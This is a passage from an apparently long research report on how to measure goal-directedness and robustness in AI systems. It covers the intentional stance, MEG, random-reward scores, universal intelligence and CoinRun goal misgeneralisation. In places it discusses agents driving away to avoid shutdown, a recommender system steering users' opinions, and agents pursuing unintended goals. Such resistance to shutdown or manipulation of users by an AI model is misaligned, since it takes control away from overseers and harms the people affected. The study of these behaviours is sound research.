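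The boundary between the system and its perturbations is also a choice. Atmospheric drag slowly brings a satellite down. If the target is a heap of scrap on the Earth's surface, a satellite without engines is an optimising system, and engines that hold it in orbit are a perturbation. If the target is the original orbit, the engines are part of the optimising system and the drag is the perturbation. On a frictionless billiard table the balls might all end up in the pockets, so someone could say that ordinary billiard balls tend towards the pockets and that friction is a perturbation.

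There is also no neutral scale for the size of a perturbation. Pressing an AI's off switch changes very little physically but may end its optimisation. To explain why this perturbation is large, we have to identify which part of the system does the optimising, which Flint hoped to avoid doing. The commenter who made this point would rather define an optimiser by its computation, such as planning towards a goal.

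## Can it be measured by how well a goal predicts behaviour?

People can usually predict the planning robot's route if they know where the parcel should go and which corridors are open. They rarely need to know the robot's physics or its program. Several measures of goal-directedness build on this by treating a system as goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has a goal helps an observer predict what it does.

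### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three stances, or strategies for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the system's make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the system will work as designed. It lets most people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, only the physical stance can predict what it will do.

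An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out which beliefs the system ought to have, given what it has been able to learn, and which desires it ought to have, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. For example, a planning robot that has just reached a barrier ought to believe that the corridor is closed and to want the parcel at the parcel point, so the observer predicts that it will take another corridor. Observers start by assuming perfect rationality and relax that assumption where they have to.

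For Dennett, any system that this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs in the fullest sense. The strategy works on people, chess computers and even clams, which stay shut until they are "convinced" that a danger has passed. It also works on lightning, which an electrician told Dennett always wants to find the best way to ground. If every successful use counted, almost everything would have goals. A passage by Dennett, quoted in the philosopher Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), suggests the stricter test of whether the intentional stance is the most efficient way to predict the system.

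The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests that a goal might pass such a test when it explains behaviour that reaches one target in many ways. An animal seeks food through many different actions, in response to many sights and smells. A physiologist would probably find no single mechanism common to all these actions and absent from the rest of the animal's behaviour, so only the goal unites them. A goal adds little to an account of a thermostat, because all the thermostat's actions go through the same switch, and a description of the switch explains them just as well.

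### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison of stances into a calculation. A system is a device if an observer describes it by a rule that leads from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by a goal it pursues. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because both descriptions are about equally simple. One of the neural networks in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, even though it only reacts to the current position, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of its weights. By the same reasoning, the robot with the enormous table of moves counts as an agent.

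The calculation starts with a set of possible devices and a set of possible goals, each with a weight that says how plausible it is in advance. Every device and every goal gives some probability to the actions that the observer saw. Let D be the weighted average of these probabilities over the devices, and A the weighted average over the goals. If the observer starts out thinking that "agent" and "device" are equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives

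probability that the system is an agent = A ÷ (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent aimed for one of the balloons and made random mistakes at some rate. Each possible device based its next move on its last move and the type of square in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion different rules even without random mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, A was about 12 in a million and D about 13 in a billion, which favoured "agent" by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the result favoured "device" by more than 200 million to 1.

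An inefficient route can be even stronger evidence of a goal than a direct one. The triangle once took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and the odds were nearly 100,000 to 1 in favour of "agent". The balloon was hard to reach, so a system without a goal would have been unlikely to get there by such a route.

But the result also depends on which explanations the observer includes. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned back before reaching it and went to the green one. The calculation strongly favoured "device" if an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, and overwhelmingly favoured "agent" if it could switch. With only these two options, random moves were rated 92% likely to come from a device, although neither explanation predicted them well. The calculation also favoured "device" when the triangle followed the walls, but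 avoiding walls wasn't among the four possible goals.

Allowing every possible device and goal, and giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions, would make the choice less arbitrary. But one possible device is a general planning program plus a goal. Describing an agent as a device then adds only the length of the planning program to the description, which limits how far the evidence can ever favour "agent". Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising descriptions for the computing time they need as well as for their length.

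The comparison fails without some preference for simple descriptions. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, let an observer attribute to a system any goal and any beliefs about its surroundings. They prove that for every deterministic system, some combination of goal and beliefs makes its behaviour the only optimal one. As with the trivial utility function, the observer can always say that the system believes it will fail unless it does exactly what it does. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they use this result to question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from other systems even in principle. They concede that such explanations are rarely useful, and that their framework can't yet rank explanations. The weights of Orseau and colleagues provide a ranking, but it depends on the observer who chooses the weights.

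In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) examine a system's internal states rather than compare predictions. They check whether these physical states change as a rational agent's beliefs would, and whether the system acts optimally given those beliefs.

### Policies that optimise a random reward

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of producing a policy. One is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that is optimal for it. Their score is

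goal-directedness = probability of getting this policy from a random reward ÷ probability of picking it at random

A score above 1 means that the policy is more likely to come from optimising something than from chance.

The earlier shutdown example is small enough to calculate. A policy has to say whether the delivery robot allows shutdown or drives away, and which wing it would settle in after driving away, so there are four policies. If each of the three final states gets a random reward, the scores are as follows:

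| First choice | Choice after driving away | Probability if picked at random | Probability from a random reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| allow shutdown | east | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.67 |
| allow shutdown | west | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.67 |
| drive away | east | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| drive away | west | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1.33 |

The robot scores higher for avoiding shutdown, for the same reason that most rewards favoured driving away in the theorems of Turner and colleagues. This is a serious weakness because a robot built to accept shutdown gets a low score however reliably it does so. Few random rewards make accepting shutdown the best choice. The score measures how common a policy is among the optimal ones, not how persistently an agent pursues one target. Thorstad's objection to counting possible values also applies, since developers don't draw an agent's goals at random.

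In larger environments nobody can go through every reward function, so Xu and Rivera estimate the score with a classifier. They generate a set of policies, half in each of the two ways, and train the classifier to identify how each policy was generated. If it assigns probability *p* to a policy having come from a random reward, the score is *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). For the robot that drives away, the correct *p* is 4/7, which gives 1.33 again. Xu and Rivera also propose a version of the score that uses rewards for only a few states or moves, because an optimal policy for such a reward often requires planning further ahead.

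Xu and Rivera tested the method on 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions. The best clue to how a policy arose was whether it stayed in the same state forever, which random policies did more often. But in environments with less structure, optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so a classifier had little to detect. A test on a simple taxi game was inconclusive. When they randomly replaced many of the actions that kept the taxi in place in trained policies, the classifier rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals. It may have learned to recognise constant movement.

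They also trained copies of an older language model, Llama 2, on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and others from only one or ten random tokens. A classifier could use the models' internal activity to tell these groups apart, even on a second set of problems. But all the copies learned to predict the same kind of text, so the result shows that the training method leaves a trace in the network, not that one copy pursues goals more than another.

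### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of goal-directedness towards a particular goal. Its main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. The cheese is on the left and on the right equally often, and the mouse sees where it is before moving left or right. The utility function is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

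To measure how well this goal predicts the mouse's behaviour, we first need to know what behaviour it predicts. Predicting perfect play would be too strict, since an agent can pursue a goal and make mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a family of candidate policies. For each average utility that is possible in the environment, the candidate is the most random policy that achieves it. They measure randomness by entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Choosing the most random policy avoids adding assumptions that the goal doesn't justify.

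When there is only one decision, the candidates have a simple form:

probability of action *a* = exp(β × U(*a*)) ÷ (sum of exp(β × U) over all available actions)

U(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a*, and β is the rationality parameter. If β is 0, the candidate acts at random. As β increases, it chooses the better action more often, and if β is infinite, it always does. If β is negative, it prefers the worse action.

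The score is the predictive accuracy of the best candidate, minus the accuracy of random guessing:

MEG = highest value, over all candidates, of the average of [ln(probability the candidate gave to the action taken) − ln(1/*n*)]

where *n* is the number of available actions and ln is the natural logarithm. If there are several decisions, their contributions are added together. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

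Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best candidate also does so with probability 0.8, which requires a β of ln 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability is then

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A candidate that moved towards the cheese with probability 0.9 would score only 0.15, because it would be too confident when the mouse goes the wrong way. If the mouse always moves towards the cheese, the best candidate predicts it perfectly and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

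The score measures the evidence that behaviour isn't random. If the less reliable mouse goes the right way in eight runs out of ten, the best candidate gives those runs a probability almost seven times as high as random guessing does. Longer tasks can provide more of this evidence, so their maximum scores are higher, and scores from tasks of different lengths aren't directly comparable. Unlike the method of Orseau and colleagues, MEG doesn't consider whether describing the system as a simple device would predict its behaviour equally well. It also covers only the situations the policy encounters. On ordinary days, the replaying robot would score as highly as the planning robot, even though their behaviour would soon diverge under distribution shift.

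### What the score ignores and what it doesn't

The scale of the utility function makes no difference to MEG. If the utilities are doubled, so that the cheese is worth 2 and its absence −2, halving β gives the same candidates and the score stays the same. A simpler method that fixed β at 1 would give a mouse that always found the cheese a log probability of −0.13 with the original numbers and −0.018 with the doubled ones. The mouse would appear more goal-directed just because someone had chosen larger numbers for the same preferences.

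The score is always zero if the system can't affect the outcome. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the only candidate is the most random policy, which predicts behaviour no better than random guessing.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always finds it. The candidate that best predicts the mouse that runs away has a β of minus infinity. Always avoiding the cheese is as unlikely by chance as always finding it, so the equal scores are reasonable if the question is whether the behaviour is related to cheese or accidental, but they are misleading if read as a measure of how much each mouse wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random action. The mouse that runs away would then score −0.69 for getting the cheese, and in this report's terms its target is to stay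 without cheese.

An observer who doesn't know the goal can try many utility functions and keep the highest score, but still has to choose which variables the functions may depend on. If these include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, through another version of the trivial utility function. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very informative. Leaving out a variable can hide a goal. The planning robot takes parcels wherever the directory says, so its choices will look much less consistent than they are if the utility function may depend on the parcel's position but not on the directory.

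A theorem implies that an observer could find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the outcome. Suppose an agent's present decisions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. Then the agent is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's, if the observer considers every utility function over each. "Tomorrow's state" has to include everything through which the agent's decisions could matter later.

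### The cliff experiments

For longer tasks, the algorithm starts with a guess for β and works backwards from the last decision. It values each action by its immediate utility and what could follow, assuming that later choices are partly random in the same way. These values determine the candidate policy. The algorithm raises β if the real policy has a higher expected utility than the candidate, and lowers β if the real policy's is lower. For the mouse with probability 0.8, the expected utility is 0.6, so β rises from 0 until the candidate also reaches 0.6. If the goal is unknown, the algorithm adjusts the utility function along with β. That search can miss the best function, so its result is only a lower bound.

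MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, but the rest of the top row is a cliff. At each step, wind blows the agent one extra square towards the top with probability 0.3. The goal square is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. For the unknown-goal scores, a small neural network represented the utility function over squares.

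In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy but took random actions some of the time. As the rate of random actions rose from 10% to 50%, the known-goal score fell from 2.4 to 0.20 and the unknown-goal score from 26.1 to 2.9. At 90%, both were close to zero, so almost random behaviour doesn't score as goal-directed, even when the goal is unknown.

The known-goal scores are surprisingly low, however, given that an agent with no random actions scored 37.8. This is probably because the candidates rarely make serious mistakes, while random actions are as common beside the cliff as anywhere else. Only a candidate with a low β can give these mistakes much probability, and it predicts the rest of the journey badly. If so, the score depends on what kind of mistakes an agent makes as well as how often it makes them. It would understate the goal-directedness of a robot that steers well but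 has a faulty motor.

The other experiment used optimal policies and made the goal easier to reach by extending it along the top row and down the last column. The scores, in nats, were:

| Length of the goal region | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The known-goal score roughly halves, although it rises a little at the end. When more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence that an agent was trying. The unknown-goal score hardly changes, because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the region. A utility function that rewards only the squares there predicts its route better than the reward it was optimising. The goal with the highest score can therefore be narrower than the real one, which matters when using this score to discover an AI system's goal.

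In the first row, the unknown-goal score is lower than the known-goal score. This shouldn't happen if the network can represent the true reward, since the search could then find it. The search probably missed the best function even in a world of 40 squares, so finding unknown goals in large systems will be hard.

### Cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard use variations on the mouse example to argue that such measures don't detect an objective property. In one variation the grid has no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and random wandering looks the same as a search. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. But MEG gives every mouse in this grid a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but reply that zero is also the highest possible score there, so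 all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. This is true, but it isn't a problem for MEG, because no behaviour in this grid is evidence of whether the mouse is seeking cheese. Any measure based on success has the same limit here, and the remedy is to test the mouse in a grid that contains cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard think the theorem about causal influence might not apply to the black hole, which the mouse can't avoid, because whether it applies depends on how someone models the mouse's influence. The definition of MEG is enough to settle the case without the theorem. If utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole, all policies have the same expected utility and the score is zero. If utility also depends on how long the mouse takes, the score may be positive, but it is then a score for a different target. The example shows that the observer has to say which outcome the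 score is about, but this is true of any measure, so it isn't a flaw in MEG.

Granularity, or telling "this cheese" from "any cheese", is a more serious problem. It affects any attempt to infer goals from a finite set of observations, but MEG has an additional weakness. Allowing more utility functions can raise the highest score but never lower it, and the formula has no penalty for strangely specific goals. Orseau and colleagues' method can give complicated goals less weight, and MacDermott and colleagues mention a similar penalty as an alternative to restricting the variables.

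The last variation puts two mice in the grid, each reacting to the other. MEG relies on a cause-and-effect diagram without loops, but here each mouse's decision depends on the other's. If they compete for the cheese, one mouse may move away from it as a bluff. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

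This objection reveals a flaw in the measure as it stands. Part of the problem disappears if the mice take turns, or if each responds to the other's previous move, because the loop then becomes a sequence of steps. An observer can also treat the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the first mouse's environment. This fails if the second mouse learns what the first is like and changes its policy, because each candidate would then face a different opponent. AI agents that work with people and other agents are often in this situation. Simpler measures work better here, because an observer can count how often a mouse gets the cheese and compare that with how often a random mouse does against the same opponent.

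### Is goal-directedness objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard also use the intentional stance itself to question whether goal attributions are objective. If attributing a goal is just a useful way of predicting a system, several attributions can be equally valid. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that whether a system has agency depends on a reference frame the observer chooses. The frame specifies where the system ends and its environment begins, which variables count as causes, which changes in behaviour count as adapting, and what makes a goal meaningful. Maximum entropy is one possible principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Without such a principle, even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees would count as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.

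A result that depends on these choices, which Abel and colleagues call arbitrary, can still be objective within the reference frame they define. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but everyone on the platform should get the same answer. Similarly, anyone who uses the same mouse, corridor and utility function will calculate 0.19 nats. Some frames are also more useful than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest that one could choose between them by how well they predict or explain behaviour.

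This is close to Dennett's position. He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They wouldn't need to think of people as having beliefs and desires, but human behaviour would still contain the patterns that the intentional stance picks out. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but not how well it will work.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) tries to reduce the observer's role by looking for a condition in the system itself. It proposes that an agent must irreversibly transform the information it receives and be able to change this transformation over time. This test might rule out some systems, but the condition is only necessary, so a system that passes may not be an agent. Passing also doesn't show which target a system pursues.

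The observer still has to choose which targets to test. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score can be misleadingly low if a system pursues something that nobody thought to include. A high score is informative about the target it was calculated for, but low scores for ten suspected targets provide little evidence about whether the system pursues an eleventh.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if people state the assumptions. They would rather run realistic simulations with many agents and watch for features such as persistence, without attributing goals to the agents. This would help with the problem of the two mice. But an observer can't tell whether an agent has persisted without deciding which outcome it was persisting towards, so the simulations would need a stated target as well.

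## How can robustness across environments be defined?

Any score for goal-directedness comes from particular situations and may be a poor guide to others. MacDermott and colleagues concede that maximum entropy goal-directedness can give very different scores to two almost identical policies. Suppose two copies of the planning robot differ only in which way they turn out of the loading bay. One enters a well-lit wing and drives straight to the parcel point. The other enters a dark wing, where its camera is useless, and wanders about. The copies would behave alike in any given corridor, but the measure covers only the corridors that each copy visits.

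A goal can also fit behaviour in one set of situations by coincidence. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the situation might expose this, because only a true goal should keep predicting behaviour after the change. A definition based on this idea needs a way to combine results from several environments.

### From one environment to many

A definition of robustness can start from a target, an environment class and a baseline. For each environment *e* in the class, let p(*e*) be the probability that the agent's policy reaches the target within a set time, and let b(*e*) be the same probability for the baseline. The general form is then

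robustness = a summary, over every environment *e* in the class, of p(*e*) compared with b(*e*)

An environment here includes whatever goes wrong in it, so the formula needs no separate term for perturbations. For example, the usual building with a barrier that falls across the main corridor after 40 seconds is one environment.

The figures below for the two delivery robots are illustrative. They assume that the planning robot sometimes loses track of its position, so it no longer does as well as the replaying robot on ordinary days.

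| Environment | Replaying robot | Planning robot |
|---|---|---|
| usual building | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| blocked corridor | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| moved start | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| moved parcel point | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Suppose a robot that turns at random would deliver 5% of its parcels in each environment. The replaying robot then does no better than chance once anything changes.

### Four ways to combine the results

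There are four main ways to turn each column into a single number:

- Weighted average: give each environment a weight, multiply each probability by its weight and add up the results.
- Worst case: take the lowest probability.
- Share above a threshold: count the environments in which the probability reaches some chosen level.
- Largest perturbation survived: arrange the perturbations by size and find the largest one at which the agent still succeeds often enough.

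The table of probabilities is enough to calculate the first three:

| Rule | Replaying robot | Planning robot |
|---|---|---|
| average, equal weights | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| average, 97% of the weight on the usual building and 1% on each other environment | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| worst case | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| share of environments at 0.75 or above | 1 in 4 | 4 in 4 |
| share of environments at 0.95 or above | 1 in 4 | 0 in 4 |

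The two averages rank the robots in opposite orders. If the other three environments share the remaining weight equally, the replaying robot comes out ahead whenever the usual building has more than about 89% of the weight. If 97% of days really are ordinary and the owners care only about the number of deliveries, they should buy the replaying robot. But such an average measures expected performance, and it is barely lowered by the replaying robot's failure as soon as anything moves.

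Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they depend on how finely someone divides the class of environments. If each of the building's 20 corridors had its own blocked-corridor environment, blocked corridors would get 20 of the 23 equal weights.

The worst case needs no weights, and dividing up the class doesn't change it. But a single hopeless environment can decide the result. If the class includes a day when every corridor is closed, both robots score 0. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a criterion that avoids this. The regret of an option in some environment is the gap between its result and the best result available there, and the criterion favours the option whose largest regret is smallest. If these two robots are the only options, the replaying robot's largest regret is 0.80 and the planning robot's is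 0.10. A day with every corridor closed adds a regret of 0 for both, so it no longer matters. (Regret also appears in theorems about whether capable agents need a model of the world.)

Worst cases are also difficult to measure. Testers may never try the environment in which an agent does worst, which makes the agent look more robust than it is. Chance can make it look less robust, because some environments will show low success rates through bad luck. For example, if an agent succeeds with probability 0.80 in each of 50 environments and testers run it 20 times in each, the lowest success rate they see will typically be about 0.60.

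A threshold produces claims that are easy to understand, such as "it delivers at least three quarters of its parcels in all four environments". However, the table shows that raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.95 reverses the ranking. With a threshold, a near miss also counts the same as a complete failure.

The largest perturbation an agent survives is most informative when perturbations differ only in amount. Testers could close corridors one at a time and record how many are closed when deliveries fall below 80%. They would still have to say which corridors they closed, because closing the only corridor that leads to the shelves disrupts deliveries more than closing five others. This rule resembles measuring how far a basin of attraction extends, and it too lacks a neutral scale for comparing different kinds of perturbation.

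Occasionally one agent dominates another, meaning that it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. The choice of rule then makes little difference, because Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus that one should reject a dominated option. Neither robot dominates here, because the replaying robot is better in the usual building. In such cases, according to Dominitz and Manski, there are several reasonable criteria but no best one.

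Dominance also depends on the environment class. If the class contains only the usual building, the replaying robot dominates. Dominitz and Manski think intelligence enters a decision mainly through the ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities. People can make the set too small by assuming knowledge nobody has, or too large by ignoring knowledge they do have. Likewise, a tester who knows that the shelves move every month should include moved shelves in the environment class, but need not include a building without floors.

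### Universal intelligence

The best-known weighted average over environments is a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework, an environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent replies with actions. Whatever earns reward is the goal in that environment, whether that is winning a game or guessing how many coins will land heads. The total reward in any environment is at most 1. The definition is

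universal intelligence of an agent = sum, over all environments *e*, of 2^(−K(*e*)) × V(*e*)

V(*e*) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *e*. K(*e*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The class contains every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a perfect result in one 10-bit environment counts as much as perfect results in 1,024 20-bit environments.

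Legg and Hutter prefer simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of favouring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They illustrate it with a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. The player wins a note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will have learned to say yes, but this time the questioner shoots the player for saying yes. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

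Their weights fit this view because an environment counts for less if it takes a longer program to describe. A game with a special rule for the thirteenth round, for example, counts for less than the same game without that rule. This makes sense for a measure of intelligence, but a test of robustness is meant to show what happens in unusual cases. A situation in which an agent could escape human control may also be rare and require a long description.

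The preference for simplicity is very strong. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Dominitz and Manski also reject the justification for this preference. They know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and note that nature contains both simple particles and complex organisms.

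The weights also depend on which computer runs the programs. Switching to another computer changes an environment's complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits. That hardly matters for a very long text, but it matters here because the formula uses complexity as an exponent. If an environment's shortest program becomes 10 bits longer, its weight falls by a factor of 1,024. Hutter helped to invent the measure, but Leike and Hutter (2015) conclude in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it is "entirely subjective". One could insist on a natural computer, such as one that a reference computer can imitate with a short program. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that someone then has to choose the reference computer.

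The definition also poses a practical problem, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly in every case. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a test from the definition isn't straightforward.

Even with agreed weights, universal intelligence would not measure robust goal-directed behaviour, because the goal changes from one environment to the next. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, pursued checkmate robustly over a large class of games. But chess counts as one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue could only play chess. Legg and Hutter therefore judge its universal intelligence to be very low, below that of a simple program that records which actions have earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeats them.

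An agent with a high score, by contrast, would try to win at chess if winning earned reward and try to lose if losing did. This flexibility shows general ability. To find out whether an agent robustly pursues one target, testers have to keep the target fixed while changing the surroundings.

### Changing what an action does

Success rates alone don't show whether a system is steering. Like the bottle cap, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe holds back water without steering anything. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. This definition excludes the rock, which would stay the same size even if the pipe were wider and water flowed past it.

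Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can choose left or right, but the floor is icy. It moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The causal graph is

mouse's choice → mouse's position → whether it gets the cheese

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

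0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. The experimenter now changes the ice, the usual place of the cheese or both, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change:

| Probability of moving as chosen | Probability that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
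| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

A mouse that is trying to get the cheese switches to the left in the two middle rows. A clockwork mouse that always goes right does equally well in the first row but never switches, so it fails the test.

The experimenter can also test whether the mouse cares about the cheese or about where it ends up, by handing out cheese at random, regardless of the mouse's position. If the mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. If it still responds, it has some other reason to prefer one side. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that labels some variables as decisions and others as the utilities that those decisions serve. They prove that the labels are correct under several assumptions, including that agents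 always make the best available choice and that experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like. The second assumption is much easier to satisfy in a simulation than in the real world.

This way of thinking can reveal influence that a designer has overlooked. To avoid giving a recommender system an incentive to change people's opinions, earlier researchers proposed that it maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of the user's actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers would usually build the model from data on past users' behaviour. If people started to react differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would therefore adapt to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence.

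Whether a system passes depends on what we count as part of it. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the system passes if it includes the process that created the thermostat. Similarly, most policies produced by reinforcement learning fail once training has ended, although the training process passes. The replaying robot also fails by itself, but it passes if the system includes owners who record a new list of moves whenever the shelves change position.

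Robustness also depends on the kind of change. The planning robot takes new routes when someone updates its directory. But if someone swaps the wires to its left and right motors, it will probably send the same commands as before and hit a wall.

It also matters whether the agent has time to learn about a change. Kenton and colleagues' mouse has many trials to get used to new ice. If the experimenter changed the ice for only one trial, after the mouse had finished learning, the mouse would have no chance to adapt. A barrier that falls in front of a moving robot is closer to the one-trial case. An agent that copes well with changes it can practise for may still cope badly with surprises, so a definition has to specify which kind of change it covers.

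The labels also depend on which variables the modeller chooses. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, the algorithm identifies position as what the mouse values. If a person and a robot share the same utility, the algorithm wrongly treats them as one agent. MacDermott and colleagues add that the test only divides systems into agents and non-agents, so it can't show that one system is more goal-directed than another.

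Adapting also doesn't guarantee success. If the mouse had a 55% chance of moving the way it chose, the right side would still be the better choice, but the mouse would get the cheese only 54% of the time. The test is therefore best used alongside success rates, since it helps to show whether a system is steering but not how much difference the steering makes.

### When several targets fit the same training

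Sometimes an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue a different target from the one its developers intended. This is called goal misgeneralisation. It can happen even if the training rewards were correct, because several targets may have earned the same rewards.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The researchers trained a neural network agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end, so the agent would earn the same rewards whether its goal was to get the coin or to reach that end. When the researchers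 then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

"Go right" and "go to the end wall" fitted this behaviour equally well. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to distinguish between them. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

Variety in training helped a lot, but only when the right feature varied. The 100,000 levels had different layouts, which taught the agent to deal with obstacles but not to look for the coin. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin much more often. This remedy depends on developers knowing which features to vary, and in a complicated environment they may not think of the one that matters.

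In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and counted how often agents got the coin on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Their baseline always moved right and jumped at random. The last column below corrects for the baseline as Lee and McShea's persistence score does, so 0 matches the baseline and 1 is perfect.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Score after correction |
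|---|---|---|
| baseline | 55.50% | 0 |
| standard trained agent | 59.13% | 0.08 |
| new method, without a human hint | 65.42% | 0.22 |
| new method, with a human hint | 71.70% | 0.36 |

An agent that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident, so a 59% rate of getting coins doesn't by itself show that an agent is trying to get them. Armstrong and colleagues think the standard agent's small advantage over such an agent may come entirely from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

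The new method, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, compares images from the new levels with images from training and proposes two reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. In the version with a hint, a person picks the correct function, and the agent then trains on the new levels using it. The 71.70% therefore measures success after further training in the new environments, not robustness to environments the agent hasn't trained in.

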